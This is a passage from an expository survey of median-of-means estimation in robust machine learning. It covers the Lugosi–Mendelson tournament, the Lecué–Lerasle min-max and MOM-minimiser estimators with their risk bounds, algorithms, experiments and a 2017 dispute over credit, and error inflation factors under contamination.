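To prove that this works, suppose more than half of the K block estimates lie within a distance t of the truth. The chosen point needs a radius no larger than the truth does to include more than half of the estimates, so it also has more than half of them within t. Any two majorities of the K blocks share at least one block. That block's estimate is within t of both the truth and the chosen point, so the chosen point is within 2t of the truth. The estimates from corrupted blocks can lie anywhere, as long as the good blocks form a majority.

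Searching every possible point is often infeasible. If the search covers only the K block estimates, the bound becomes 3t, and the estimator tolerates the same number of spoiled blocks.

### The breakdown number

A finite estimate can still be useless, even from an estimator with a breakdown point of 1. Lecué and Lerasle therefore proposed a stricter measure, the breakdown number, in their 2017 preprint. It is meant to count how many arbitrary samples someone has to add before the estimator no longer achieves a given rate with probability at least 1 − δ. An estimator's rate is the order of the error it achieves on n clean samples, for instance σ²d/n for the squared error in linear regression with d parameters and noise variance σ².

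That is how the preprint describes it in words, but its formula takes the smallest number of added samples for which the estimator still achieves the rate. This would be zero for every estimator that works on clean data, so the verbal description must be the intended one. The published version of *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2020) drops both the term and the formula and gives the number of outliers up to which the best rate holds. This number is still of order n times the squared-error rate.

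With the 0-1 loss, outliers hardly matter as long as their share of the data is small compared with ERM's ordinary sampling error. If that error has rate r, the number of outliers among n samples can be as large as the order of n × r. For linear classifiers, r = √(d/n), so they can absorb on the order of √(dn) corrupted samples.

When the loss is unbounded, robustness to outliers has to come from the blocks. In linear regression with n samples and d parameters, splitting the data into K blocks contributes a squared error of order σ²K/n, and estimating the parameters contributes σ²d/n regardless of K. K can therefore grow to about d without changing the order of the total error. Since K must be more than twice the number of outliers, the estimator can tolerate a number of outliers of order d, or a fraction of order d/n of the sample. The breakdown number is in effect K/2 at the largest K that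 does not worsen the rate.

With 100 parameters and 10,000 samples, this comes to around 100 outliers, ignoring constants. Beyond that number, the estimator degrades gradually. K has to grow with the number of outliers, and the preprint shows that the squared error then grows roughly in proportion to their share of the data.

If only s of the d coefficients differ from zero, the rate improves to σ²s·log(ed/s)/n, where e ≈ 2.718. The number of outliers that an estimator can absorb at this rate is of order s·log(ed/s), which is about 49 for 10 nonzero coefficients out of 500. An estimator can absorb fewer outliers at a better rate because the error they cause must stay within a smaller sampling error.

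The preprint gives the breakdown number for d parameters as σ²d. Taken literally, this would make the number of tolerable outliers depend on the data's units. The published theorem divides by the noise variance, so the units cancel.

The theorem also has explicit constants, which are restrictive. The number of blocks must be at least 8 times the number of outliers, which keeps at least seven-eighths of the blocks clean, the same proportion as in the example with 7 spoiled blocks out of 56. Outliers can make up at most 1/768 of the data, and less for some distributions. For 10,000 samples, the theorem covers no more than 13 outliers, while the plain median stays finite with 4,999 of them.

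## Comparing models by their block losses, 2016 to 2020

The theorem that covers only 13 outliers in 10,000 samples concerns an estimator that compares two models at a time, using the median of the differences between their block losses rather than the median of one model's losses. Lugosi and Mendelson introduced this kind of comparison for regression in 2016, and Lecué and Lerasle turned it into a simpler estimator in 2017.

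A more obvious way to protect empirical risk minimization is to replace each model's average loss with a median-of-means estimate and pick the model with the lowest estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson call this tempting, but the median is not linear, so it is difficult to control the errors of all the estimated losses at once.

### Medians of differences

Suppose three models have the following block losses on K = 3 blocks.

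| Block | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A's median loss is 0.05 lower than C's. But A's loss minus C's is −0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 on the three blocks, so the median difference favors C by 0.05. A's median loss comes from block 2 and C's from block 3, so comparing the medians mixes differences between the models with differences between the blocks. With averages, the two comparisons always give the same result, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

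Two models' losses on the same samples share most of their noise. Suppose Y = f\*(X) + noise, where f\* is the best model in the class and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Even the squared loss of f\* varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.4σ², so the median of its average losses on K blocks estimates its risk with an error of order σ²√(K/n).

The distance ‖f − f\*‖ between a model f and f\* is the root-mean-square difference of their predictions. When f is close to f\*, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 2σ‖f − f\*‖, because most of the noise cancels. The median of the block means of this difference has an error of order σ‖f − f\*‖√(K/n), while the true difference in risk is ‖f − f\*‖². The comparison can therefore distinguish the models once ‖f − f\*‖ exceeds the order of σ√(K/n), which corresponds to an excess risk R(f)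 − R(f\*) of order σ²K/n. With 10,000 samples and 100 blocks, this excess risk is 0.01σ², compared with 0.1σ² for separate medians, ignoring constants.

The smaller order is a fast rate. Proofs of fast rates for ERM rely on localization, which studies only the models near f\*, where loss differences fluctuate little. In their 2020 paper, Lecué and Lerasle say that this technique does not apply directly when plain minimisation uses a median instead of the average. In their 2017 preprint, they made the stronger claim that minimisers of the median loss cannot reach the fast rates.

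### The tournament

Lugosi and Mendelson's tournament needs a target accuracy r, chosen in advance. It splits the data into three equal parts, one for each step.

1. The first part provides a distance check, which they call the referee. For each pair of models, it averages the absolute difference of their predictions within small blocks and takes the median. If the result is below a threshold proportional to r, the models are too close to compare reliably, and their match counts as a draw. This step uses the inputs but not the labels.
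2. The second part provides K blocks on which all the other pairs play their matches. A model wins a block if its average squared loss there is lower than its opponent's, and it wins the match if it wins more than half of the blocks. Every model that loses no match goes through.
3. The third part decides among the survivors. To pass this round against a rival g, a model f must have an average of 2(g(X) − f(X))(f(X) − Y) that is not clearly negative on more than half of the blocks. This quantity is the rate at which the squared loss changes as one moves from f towards g, so a clearly negative value means that moving towards g would help. The final choice can be any survivor that passes against all the others.

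Without a distance check, the matches can eliminate every model. Among the three models above, A beats B on blocks 1 and 2, B beats C on blocks 1 and 3, and C beats A on blocks 2 and 3. Each model loses one match, which is enough to eliminate it.

With high probability, f\* wins every match that the referee allows. Any other model can then survive only if the referee disallowed its match with f\*, so all survivors lie within a constant multiple of r of f\*. Only the matches involving f\* have to be reliable, although nobody knows which matches those are.

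The tournament has a third step because a small distance does not always mean a small excess risk. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, excess risk equals squared distance, and any model that passes the second step is good enough.

The number of blocks, K, is proportional to nr²/σ² when the target accuracy r is below σ, and the failure probability falls exponentially in K. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no method can improve on this probability except in the constant in the exponent. Their general theorem assumes that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and that fourth moments are not much larger than the squares of the second moments. According to their 2019 survey, Mendelson later devised a different tournament for arbitrary classes.

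Nobody can run such a tournament over a large class of models. If a linear model has 100 coefficients and each can take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible models and about 5 × 10¹⁹⁹ pairs to compare. With continuous coefficients, the number of pairs is infinite.

### The min-max estimator

Lecué and Lerasle's estimator also rests on pairwise differences but needs no referee. It gives each model f a score, which is the largest median difference that any rival g can achieve against it, and picks the model with the lowest score:

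f̂ = argmin over f of max over g of MoM(ℓ_f − ℓ_g),

where ℓ_f and ℓ_g are the losses of f and g on the same samples. A score is never negative, because a model compared with itself gives 0.

In the example, C beats A by a median of 0.05, A beats B by 0.10, and B beats C by 0.10. These comparisons form a cycle, but the estimator still picks A because its worst defeat is the smallest of the three.

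If the true risks were known, this rule would pick f\*, since no other candidate has a lower risk. With K = 1 the rule reduces to ERM. For larger K, it generally gives a different answer from minimising the median loss. Lecué and Lerasle trace the idea of building an estimator from pairwise differences to Le Cam and Birgé, who used robust tests to compare probability densities.

### The quadratic and multiplier parts

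The proofs for both methods split the difference between two squared losses into two parts:

(f(X) − Y)² − (f\*(X) − Y)² = (f(X) − f\*(X))² + 2(f(X) − f\*(X))(f\*(X) − Y).

The squared term, called the quadratic part, is never negative, so it always counts in favour of f\*. The other term is the multiplier part, in which the noise f\*(X) − Y multiplies the difference between the models. It can have either sign on a given block, but in a convex class its expected value is never negative.

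As f moves closer to f\*, the quadratic part shrinks faster than the multiplier part. For example, with blocks of 100 samples and normal noise that is independent of the inputs, at a distance of 0.5σ the quadratic part averages 0.25σ² and the multiplier part has a standard deviation of 0.1σ², so f has a lower loss than f\* on fewer than 1 per cent of blocks. At a distance of 0.1σ, the average is 0.01σ² and the standard deviation is 0.02σ², and f has the lower loss on about 31 per cent of blocks. At 0.05σ, the share is about 40 per cent.

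A short proof for the min-max estimator appears in *A remark on "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017). It starts from two bounds that their tournament paper had already established for suitable r and K. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cK), where c is a constant, they hold for all models in the class at once:

- If f is at least r away from f\*, its block loss exceeds that of f\* by at least γ₁‖f − f\*‖² on 99 per cent of the blocks.
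- If f is closer than r, the multiplier part is within γ₂r² of its expected value on 99 per cent of the blocks.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, with γ₁ larger than γ₂. The proof then takes three steps.

1. The best model f\* has a low score. It beats any distant rival on nearly every block. Against a nearby rival, the quadratic part can only help f\*, and the multiplier part is at least −γ₂r² on nearly every block. No rival can therefore beat f\* by a median of more than γ₂r².
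2. The estimator picks the model with the lowest score, so the score of f̂ is also at most γ₂r². In particular, the median difference between the losses of f̂ and f\* is at most γ₂r².
3. If f̂ were at least r away from f\*, this median would be at least γ₁r², which is too large. So f̂ lies within r of f\*.

The same reasoning limits the expected multiplier part to 2γ₂r², which gives an excess risk of at most (1 + 2γ₂)r².

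The argument also works under adversarial contamination, as long as the attacker's samples fall in no more than 40 per cent of the blocks. Lugosi and Mendelson note that both parts are in the right range on 98 per cent of the blocks, so the median would stay in that range even if an attacker changed another 40 per cent. The two bounds describe the clean sample before anyone tampers with it, so the samples left untouched need not be independent.

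Lecué and Lerasle's own proof uses a different margin. With seven-eighths of the blocks clean, they show that each part behaves well on at least seven-eighths of those, or 49/64 of all blocks. Any two sets of at least that size overlap in more than half of the blocks, which is enough to control the median.

The quadratic part needs an assumption about the inputs. If two models differed only on inputs that occur once in a million samples, most blocks would contain no evidence of the difference. Lecué and Lerasle rule this out by requiring ‖f − f\*‖ to be at most a constant θ₀ times the mean absolute difference between the two models' predictions. For linear models with normal inputs, θ₀ is √(π/2), or about 1.25.

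### How the error grows with the number of outliers

Lecué and Lerasle's *Supplementary material to "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"* proves a squared error ‖f̂ − f\*‖² of order σ²K/n for regression without a penalty on model complexity. K must be at least 8 times the number of outliers and at least K\*, which is of order nr²/σ², where r² is now the squared error achievable on clean data. The estimator therefore keeps the clean-data rate with up to about K\*/8 outliers, which is of order nr² for a fixed noise level. With more outliers, the squared error grows as the number of outliers divided by n.

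The theorem assumes additive contamination. The clean samples can come from different distributions, provided those distributions have certain second moments in common with the target distribution.

For linear regression, where the clean-data rate is σ²d/n, the supplement gives a limit of d/8 outliers. With 1,000 parameters and a million samples, the squared error stays on the order of 0.001σ² up to 125 outliers. It is about twice as large with 250 outliers and four times as large with 500. Redundant features do not count towards d, so if 500 features are all linear combinations of the same 20, d is 20.

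These are statements about orders of magnitude, and the constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. For normal inputs and independent noise, the bound on the squared error is about 970,000σ²K/n, and 99 per cent confidence requires about 7,000 blocks. Even with only a few parameters, reducing the bound to σ² would take nearly 7 billion samples. The theorem also requires blocks of at least 151 samples for such inputs, so it allows at most 8 outliers in a dataset of 10,000.

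The supplement compares the result with a lower bound for clean data with normal noise, which is of order σ²log(1/δ)/n, as it is for a single mean. Since δ is exponentially small in K, the theorem's order of σ²K/n matches this bound. The match shows that an error of this order is unavoidable at this confidence level, but it does not show that outliers must increase the error as much as the theorem allows.

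In practice, nobody knows the number of outliers that K has to exceed. Lecué and Lerasle adapt Lepski's method. For each possible K, it collects the models whose scores are below a threshold proportional to K/n. It then finds the smallest K for which this set and the sets for all larger K have a model in common, and returns one of the models they share. This model is almost as good as if the right K had been known, but the thresholds depend on θ₀ and the noise level.

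The simulations used cross-validation to choose the number of blocks, K, with medians in place of averages on the held-out data. Cross-validation selected K = 1, the ordinary non-robust method, when there were no outliers, and larger values as outliers were added.

### The objection of December 2017

In a preprint dated 4 December 2017, Lecué and Lerasle describe their new estimators as "easily computable in practice" and call the step to a computationally tractable procedure an "ultimate breakthrough". Lugosi and Mendelson's *Remark*, dated 20 December, disputes how much of this was new and how much of it Lecué and Lerasle had proved.

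Lugosi and Mendelson call the preprint's theoretical contribution "somewhat overstated". They argue that it largely re-proves the technical results of their tournament paper, from which the guarantee for the min-max estimator follows almost immediately. The three-step proof above supports them on this point, since all the difficult probability theory is in the two bounds it starts from. Extending the argument to estimators with a penalty on model complexity takes a few more pages but again draws on earlier lemmas.

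They also consider the robustness unsurprising, because any method based on medians or other quantiles tolerates changes to a minority of the values. They say the proof would lead one to expect the preprint's assumption that the number of outliers is only a small fraction of the number of blocks.

Their remaining objection concerns computation. The preprint proposed approximating the estimator by alternating descent, which improves f and its rival g in turn using the block with the median loss difference. Lugosi and Mendelson doubted that anyone had shown that this algorithm finds an approximate solution in polynomial time with the same guarantees. In particular, they questioned whether such a solution would keep the tournament's combination of accuracy and high confidence, which they considered its main novelty. The preprint had itself listed the convergence of its algorithms among the questions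 for future work, so the dispute was over the word "computable", not a faulty proof.

The version published in 2020 is more modest. It no longer mentions a breakthrough. Instead, it says that the estimator "suggests" modifications of standard algorithms, which it tests as a proof of concept. It also states that the main bounds can be proved by adapting either two of Lugosi and Mendelson's lemmas or two from an earlier paper by Lecué and Lerasle. The supplement cites the *Remark* and says that it repeats the proofs for completeness.

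Lecué and Lerasle still claim several advances, including a min-max estimator that needs no estimate of the distance between models and a simpler method for choosing K than their earlier one. They also believe their bounds on excess risk are the first for an estimator of this kind that chooses K from the data.

The paper does not prove that its algorithm computes the estimator. The min-max problem may not be convex in f or concave in g, so standard convergence theorems do not cover it. To define descent steps, the paper assumes that the same block remains the median under small changes to both models. It also reports that the algorithm can get stuck near poor solutions if the blocks stay fixed. In a simulation with 200 samples and 300 features, drawing new blocks at every step avoided this, and the objective fell to zero, as it should at an exact solution. This result does not guarantee that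 the algorithm will do as well on other datasets.

The three-step proof works for any model with a score of at most γ₂r², so an algorithm would not have to find the exact minimiser. The supplement contains a similar result for the version with a penalty. As of 2020, nobody had proved that descent reaches a model with such a low score. Checking the score is also difficult, because this requires finding the worst rival in the whole class, and that search can itself get stuck.

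## Training on the block with the median loss, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Lecué and colleagues did away with the search for a rival. They went back to the simpler idea of estimating each model's risk with MoM and picking the model with the lowest estimate. They call the result the MOM minimiser:

f̂ = argmin over f of MoM(ℓ_f).

With K = 1, this estimator is ERM. The min-max estimator scores each model against every other model in the class, but this one uses only the model's own block losses. Lecué and colleagues proved a risk bound for this estimator and designed a training algorithm inspired by it, which takes each gradient step on a single block.

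### The risk bound

The bound depends on three properties of the loss and the class of models.

- **L** limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output. If two models' outputs on a sample differ by 1, their losses there differ by at most L. For the hinge and logistic losses, L = 1.
- **θ** is an upper limit on the root-mean-square output of any model in the class. It requires only a finite second moment, so the inputs can be heavy-tailed.
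- **C** is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Give each clean sample a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the model for which the sum of outputs times signs is largest. C is the expected value of that sum.

Suppose K is more than 4 times the number of outliers, εn, and let Δ = 1/4 − εn/K. The 2018 preprint then states that

R(f̂) ≤ R(f\*) + 4L · max(4C/n, 2θ√(K/n)) with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Δ²K),

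where f\* is the model in the class with the lowest risk. The risk here is the expected hinge or logistic loss, not the error rate.

The proof has the same structure as the one for a single mean.

1. The chosen model's median block loss is no higher than that of f\*. Its excess risk is therefore at most the error of the median for f̂ plus the error of the median for f\*.
2. For any model, the median can be off by more than x only if at least half of the block losses are. By Chebyshev's inequality, the expected share of clean blocks that miss by this much is at most 1/8 when x is large enough. Covering all models at once, rather than one fixed in advance, adds at most another 1/8.
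3. Outliers spoil at most a share εn/K of the blocks. Chance can push the number of misses above its expected value, but it adds more than a share Δ only with probability exp(−2Δ²K).

The four shares must add up to no more than one half. Sampling error accounts for two shares of an eighth each, which leaves a quarter for the outliers and chance, so εn/K must be less than 1/4. The factor of four in the equivalent condition K > 4εn comes from a choice made in the proof. A larger x would shrink the two eighths and bring the requirement closer to K > 2εn, but it would also weaken the bound.

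The constants in the preprint don't quite match its proof. The proof sets x = 8L · max(θ√(K/n), 4C/n), but the next formula has 4L instead of 8L. Keeping the 8L and counting the errors for both models gives 16L · max(θ√(K/n), 4C/n), two to four times the printed bound.

The theorem assumes additive contamination, but the same counting argument works for an attacker who sees the data, as long as the blocks are drawn independently of the data. For every model, at most a share 1/4 + Δ of the blocks give an inaccurate estimate of the loss before the attack. Replacing εn samples corrupts at most εn more blocks, so the total share is again at most one half.

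### A slower rate, with fewer assumptions

The MOM minimiser's error falls as √(K/n), while the min-max estimator achieves K/n in regression, but the MOM minimiser does not need the assumption that differences between models show up in most blocks. Lecué and colleagues say this assumption fails in recommendation systems, for example, because each sample contains only one entry of a large table.

The slow rate may be a limit of the proof more than of the method. Lecué and colleagues measured how fast the excess error rate fell as n grew on simulated data without outliers. It fell as n^(−0.51) for two interlocking half-moons, where ERM is also slow, and as n^(−1.1) for two normal clouds, where theory predicts a fast rate for ERM. The rate on the clouds was also fast when they kept one partition throughout. This last result is evidence against the claim in Lecué and Lerasle's 2017 preprint that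 minimisers of the median loss cannot reach fast rates, although it comes from a single simulated dataset.

For linear classifiers with d parameters, C is at most about θ√(nd), so the bound is of order Lθ√(max(d, K)/n). K can grow to the order of d without changing the order of the bound, so the estimator can tolerate on the order of d outliers. ERM with the 0-1 loss can tolerate on the order of √(dn), which is far more when n is much larger than d. The theorem therefore does not support the statement by Lecué and colleagues that their estimator keeps its rate under "the same conditions on the number of outliers" as ERM with the 0-1 loss.

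### One gradient step per partition

The algorithm starts from initial parameters u₀. The user chooses K between 3 and n/2, the number of steps T, and a sequence of step sizes. Each step goes as follows.

1. Shuffle the n samples.
2. Cut them into K blocks.
3. Compute the current model's loss on every sample and average the losses within each block.
4. Find the block whose average is the median.
5. Add up the gradients of the loss over the samples in that block, multiply by the step size and subtract the result from the parameters.

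After T steps, the algorithm returns the last set of parameters.

In the example with 15 losses, the median block is block 2, with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1, so the step uses only those three samples. If an attacker replaces a loss in block 1 with 900, the median moves to block 5, and the step uses the losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 instead. The sample with the loss of 900 does not directly influence the model.

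Without steps 3 and 4, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a small random batch. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, Lecué and colleagues describe the choice of block as the only addition. The same change can be made to other descent methods, and Laforgue and colleagues proposed an algorithm for losses defined on pairs of samples.

### Why the blocks have to change

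Like the min-max algorithm, this one can get stuck if the blocks stay the same. Suppose the model is a single number u with the squared loss, and there are three blocks of two samples: (−1, 1), (1.2, 1.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average losses are u² + 1, (u − 1.2)² and (u − 0.5)².

At u = 0, the three block losses are 1, 1.44 and 0.25. The first block has the median loss, and its gradient is zero because u = 0 minimizes that block's loss. The algorithm stops there with a median loss of 1, although the median loss at u = 0.85 is only about 0.12. With small steps, the algorithm ends at 0 from any starting point below about 0.18.

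Shuffling the samples between blocks lets u move away from 0, because only the original pairing, of the 15 possible for these six samples, gives a median block with zero gradient there. For example, if the next partition is (−1, 1.2), (1, 0.5) and (1.2, 0.5), the average losses are 1.22, 0.625 and 0.845. The third block is the median, and the step moves u towards 0.85.

### What the convergence theorem proves

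Because the algorithm draws new blocks at every step, it no longer minimises the median loss of any one partition. Lecué and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its parameters converge to the minimiser of the median loss averaged over all random partitions of the dataset. The risk bound covers only the MOM minimiser, which is a different model. They expect the two objectives to be close, since the median loss should vary little between partitions, but they do not prove this. The theorem also does not bound how many steps the parameters need to get close to their limit.

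Some of its assumptions are standard for stochastic gradient descent. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1/t. The gradients must also be bounded. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the gradient on a misclassified sample has the same norm as the input vector, so normally distributed inputs, including those in the paper's own simulations, violate this assumption.

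Another assumption is that the averaged objective has a single minimum and that, on average, a step from any other point leads towards it. Lecué and colleagues support this with a plot of the median loss, averaged over 300 random partitions, as one parameter of a linear classifier varies. The curve is not convex, but it seems to have only one minimum.

The last assumption is specific to median-of-means. The median block must remain the median when the parameters change slightly, since otherwise the objective has no gradient at that point. Lecué and colleagues prove that this holds when the block averages have a bounded hazard rate, which is the density at a value divided by the probability of exceeding it. Exponential and Cauchy distributions have bounded hazard rates, but the normal distribution does not.

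### Running time

Let V(m) be the cost of computing the loss on m samples and G(m) the cost of a gradient step on m samples. Sorting K block losses takes on the order of K ln K operations, so the total cost of T steps is of order

T · (K·V(m) + K ln K + G(m)).

For logistic regression and other methods whose running time is proportional to the number of samples, this comes to T(n + K ln K). Gradient descent on the full dataset takes about the same time, Tn. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with batches of m samples takes only Tm. The median-block algorithm takes longer because it computes all n losses to choose m samples.

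The comparison is more favourable for kernel methods, which use a matrix of similarities between all pairs of samples. According to Lecué and colleagues, a step of kernel logistic regression takes on the order of n^2.373 operations, where 2.373 is the exponent of the fastest matrix multiplication known at the time. Median blocks reduce this to n²/K + K ln K + (n/K)^2.373. For n = 20,000 samples and K = 100 blocks, that is about 4 million operations instead of 16 billion, ignoring constants.

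Lecué and colleagues also describe a faster version that compares samples only within blocks. In the same example, it needs 4 million similarities instead of 400 million. It has to keep the blocks fixed to compute the similarities only once, so it can get stuck in a local minimum and needs more data to work well.

They timed training and prediction together on two overlapping normal clouds, with 20,000 samples for training and 20,000 for testing.

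| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, Huber loss | 0.0078 |
| Random forest | 0.21 |
| Logistic regression, median block | 1.05 |
| Perceptron, median block | 1.06 |
| Kernel logistic regression, median block, fast version | 1.2 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 |
| Kernel logistic regression, median block | 13.6 |

The fast kernel version took about an eighth as long as the support vector machine, another kernel method, with comparable accuracy. The linear versions were about 135 times slower than stochastic gradient descent from a standard software library. The table has no entry for ordinary kernel logistic regression, so it doesn't test the largest speedup the formulas predict.

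### Experiments with 30 outliers

The main simulation has 600 clean points in two clouds and 30 outliers near (24, 8). Lecué and colleagues set K = 120 blocks because their theorem requires more than four blocks per outlier. They trained median-block versions of the perceptron, logistic regression and kernel logistic regression, and measured accuracy on clean test data. Over 50 simulated datasets, the median-block versions were robust to the outliers, while the standard versions were not.

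The theorem does not explain this success. It requires K to be greater than 120. At 120, Δ is zero and the guaranteed probability is −1. A guarantee with 99 per cent confidence would take at least 216 blocks, with fewer than three samples each. Even then, the printed bound would allow an excess hinge loss of about 6, while a model that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of 1.

When Lecué and colleagues varied the number of blocks, K, accuracy changed sharply at around 60, which is twice the number of outliers and the limit for worst-case placement. Accuracy did not drop again for larger K, which they think may be due to the symmetry of the two clouds.

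These outliers are easy to recognise because they lie far from everything else and any good classifier has a very large loss on them. Lecué and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods for removing outliers before training also work well on this dataset. They argue that these methods fail in other cases because they may delete genuine extreme values or miss a small group of mislabelled points in the middle of the data.

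They also compared median-block logistic regression with two older robust methods, on data with 2 per cent corruption. One replaces the median of block losses with Huber's estimator of the average loss, which limits the influence of extreme values. The other runs ERM with a bounded loss, Tukey's biweight. With two input dimensions, all three performed about equally well. With 200 dimensions, the bounded loss did poorly, perhaps because it has more local minima there. The median-block method was usually the fastest.

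### Pulsars, and the two uses of K

HTRU2 is a public dataset of 17,898 candidate signals from radio telescopes. The task is to tell pulsars, a rare type of neutron star, from noise. Lecué and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this many times. The median-block methods did about as well as the best standard method, and K = 10 gave the best results.

With ten blocks, five well-placed samples can break the median, so the result provides little evidence about robustness. It fits what Lecué and colleagues expected for data with few outliers, where accuracy should improve as K falls and the method approaches ERM.

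They also used the algorithm to look for outliers, scoring each sample by how often it falls in the median block. Lecué and Lerasle had already described such a count as a by-product of their earlier algorithms. Each step selects one of the K blocks, so the average score after T steps is T/K. On the simulated data, with T = 2,000 and K = 120, the average was about 17, and all 30 outliers scored 0. The blocks have to change at every step, because otherwise the clean samples that share a block with an outlier would get the same score as the outlier.

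On HTRU2, a noticeable group of low-scoring samples appeared only when K was around 1,000, because larger blocks dilute the effect of each outlier. With 10 blocks, each block has about 1,790 samples, and a loss that is 10 too high raises the block's average by less than 0.006. With 1,000 blocks, it raises the average by more than 0.5, which is often enough to move the block away from the median. Lecué and colleagues conclude that K should be small for classification, though still large enough for the number of outliers, and much larger for outlier detection.

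The score measures how unusual a sample's loss is during training. A distant point on the correct side of the boundary has a low loss, and Lecué and colleagues note that the method would not detect it. Conversely, a genuine sample that is hard to classify can get a low score. HTRU2 has no list of faulty samples, so the experiment cannot show how many low-scoring samples were faulty. The method is also slow on large datasets. Keeping the average score at 20 with 1,000 blocks takes 20,000 steps, each computing the loss on every sample.

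### Ordinary losses with harmful gradients

The algorithm selects a block by its loss and then uses that block's gradient. Lecué and colleagues reason that the median block should contain no outliers, but a sample can have an ordinary loss and an enormous gradient. Their experiments do not include such an attack. The following example is hypothetical and relies only on the update rule.

On the same simulated clouds, the rule f(x) = −(x₁ + x₂)/2 classifies about 88 per cent of clean points correctly. An attacker plants a sample at (1000, −1000) with label +1. The rule outputs 0 for this sample, so its hinge loss is 1. About 12 per cent of clean points have a loss that high or higher. In a block of five, the planted sample raises the average loss by only about 0.13, so its block can easily be the one with the median loss. But its gradient has a length of about 1,400, compared with about 1.2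 for a typical misclassified clean point.

If the algorithm selects that block with a step size of 0.01, the weights jump from (−0.5, −0.5) to about (9.5, −10.5), and accuracy on clean data falls to about 52 per cent. Later steps on clean blocks would pull the weights back, since the planted sample now has a loss and a gradient of zero. Once the model has recovered, the sample can disrupt it again. The step size shrinks during training, which makes later jumps smaller, but a step of 0.0005 at the end would still leave the model with an accuracy of about 80 per cent.

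This weakness is in the algorithm, not the MOM minimiser, which depends on the values of the losses and not on their gradients, and whose risk bound holds whatever the attacker plants. The damage can also be detected from the median loss, because the average hinge loss on clean data rises from 0.33 to about 6.7 after the bad step. An algorithm that kept the parameters with the lowest median loss, instead of the final ones, would avoid returning such a model.

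Selecting blocks by loss also does not help at the start of training if all the weights are 0. Every sample then has the same loss, so all the blocks tie, and a block of five from the simulated data contains an outlier about 22 per cent of the time.

### One sample per block

When K = n, each block contains one sample, so the MOM minimiser is the model with the lowest median loss over individual samples. For the squared loss, this is least median of squares, a regression method that Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984. Its breakdown point is close to one half, but its error typically shrinks only as n^(−1/3).

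Minimising the median of the losses can give a different estimate from the median of the data. If the model is a single number, least median of squares gives the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the samples. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, that interval runs from 0 to 0.69, so the estimate is about 0.35, whereas the median is 0.69.

Lecué and colleagues' results do not extend to this case. Their theorem requires K to be less than n, their algorithm stops at n/2, and the squared loss violates the condition on L unless the labels and the models' outputs are bounded.

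In classification, single-sample blocks make the objective nearly useless. Suppose a linear rule classifies 316 of 630 samples correctly, about as many as random guessing would. Multiplying its weights by a large enough number brings the hinge loss on all 316 down to 0. The median loss is then also 0, so a better classifier cannot achieve a lower one. Larger blocks make this harder, because a block's loss is 0 only if the rule classifies every sample in it correctly. With blocks of m samples, scaling the weights of a rule with accuracy a can bring the median to 0 when a^m is greater than 1/2. At 99 per cent accuracy, this is possible with blocks of up to 68 samples, unless the user limits the size of the weights.

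## The error inflation factor, 2020 to 2021

The risk bound for the MOM minimiser requires more than four blocks per outlier, although the median needs only slightly more than two. Laforgue and colleagues studied the simpler problem of estimating one mean and worked out how the error bound grows as the contamination fraction ε approaches one half. They posted the paper in 2020 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021.

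Under additive contamination, the bound has the form of the clean-data bound multiplied by an error inflation factor, which depends on ε and on the number of blocks the user chooses.

### From clean blocks to γ and Γ

The user picks a value a(ε) between 2ε and 1, and uses at least a·n blocks. The outliers can spoil at most εn of them, so the share of clean blocks is at least

η = (a − ε)/a,

which is more than one half because a is greater than 2ε. With ε = 0.1 and a = 0.6, at least 5/6 of the blocks are clean and at most 1/6 are spoiled. The difference between the two shares, 2η − 1 = (a − 2ε)/a, is the clean blocks' lead. Here it is 2/3.

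The proof has three steps.

1. If the median misses the mean μ by more than t, at least half of the blocks do. Even if all the spoiled blocks are among them, a fraction (2η − 1)/(2η) of the clean blocks must miss too. In the example this is 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when there are no outliers.
2. The clean blocks miss independently. If each one misses with probability p, the probability that at least s out of N miss is at most 2^N · p^s.
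3. By Chebyshev's inequality, p is at most σ²/(mt²). Setting K to 2 ln(1/δ)/(2η − 1), rounded up, and solving for the t that makes the failure probability δ gives the bound.

For data with finite variance, the result is

|MoM − μ| ≤ 4√e · γ · σ√((1 + ln(1/δ))/n), where γ = η/(2η − 1)^(3/2) = √a · (a − ε)/(a − 2ε)^(3/2).

A small lead of clean blocks over contaminated ones increases the error in two ways. Fewer clean blocks have to be inaccurate before the median is, so each block needs a wider margin of error, which contributes η/(2η − 1). Reaching the same confidence also takes more, and therefore smaller, blocks, which contributes another 1/√(2η − 1).

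If the clean data are sub-Gaussian with parameter ρ (for normal data, ρ is the standard deviation), an exponential bound on p can replace Chebyshev's. The number of blocks is then a·n at every confidence level, and

|MoM − μ| ≤ 4Γρ√(ln(1/δ)/n), where Γ = 1/√(2η − 1) = √(a/(a − 2ε)).

Since a is less than 1, the lead is always below 1 − 2ε. As ε approaches one half, γ therefore grows at least as fast as (1 − 2ε)^(−3/2) and Γ at least as fast as (1 − 2ε)^(−1/2). Neither grows faster than this for the four choices of a that Laforgue and colleagues study. Their poster about the work states that, for most choices, γ is at most 3√5/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2) and Γ is at most √5/√(1 − 2ε).

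The arithmetic choice is a = (1 + 2ε)/2, the midpoint of 2ε and 1. The factors are then γ = √(1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2) and Γ = √((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)).

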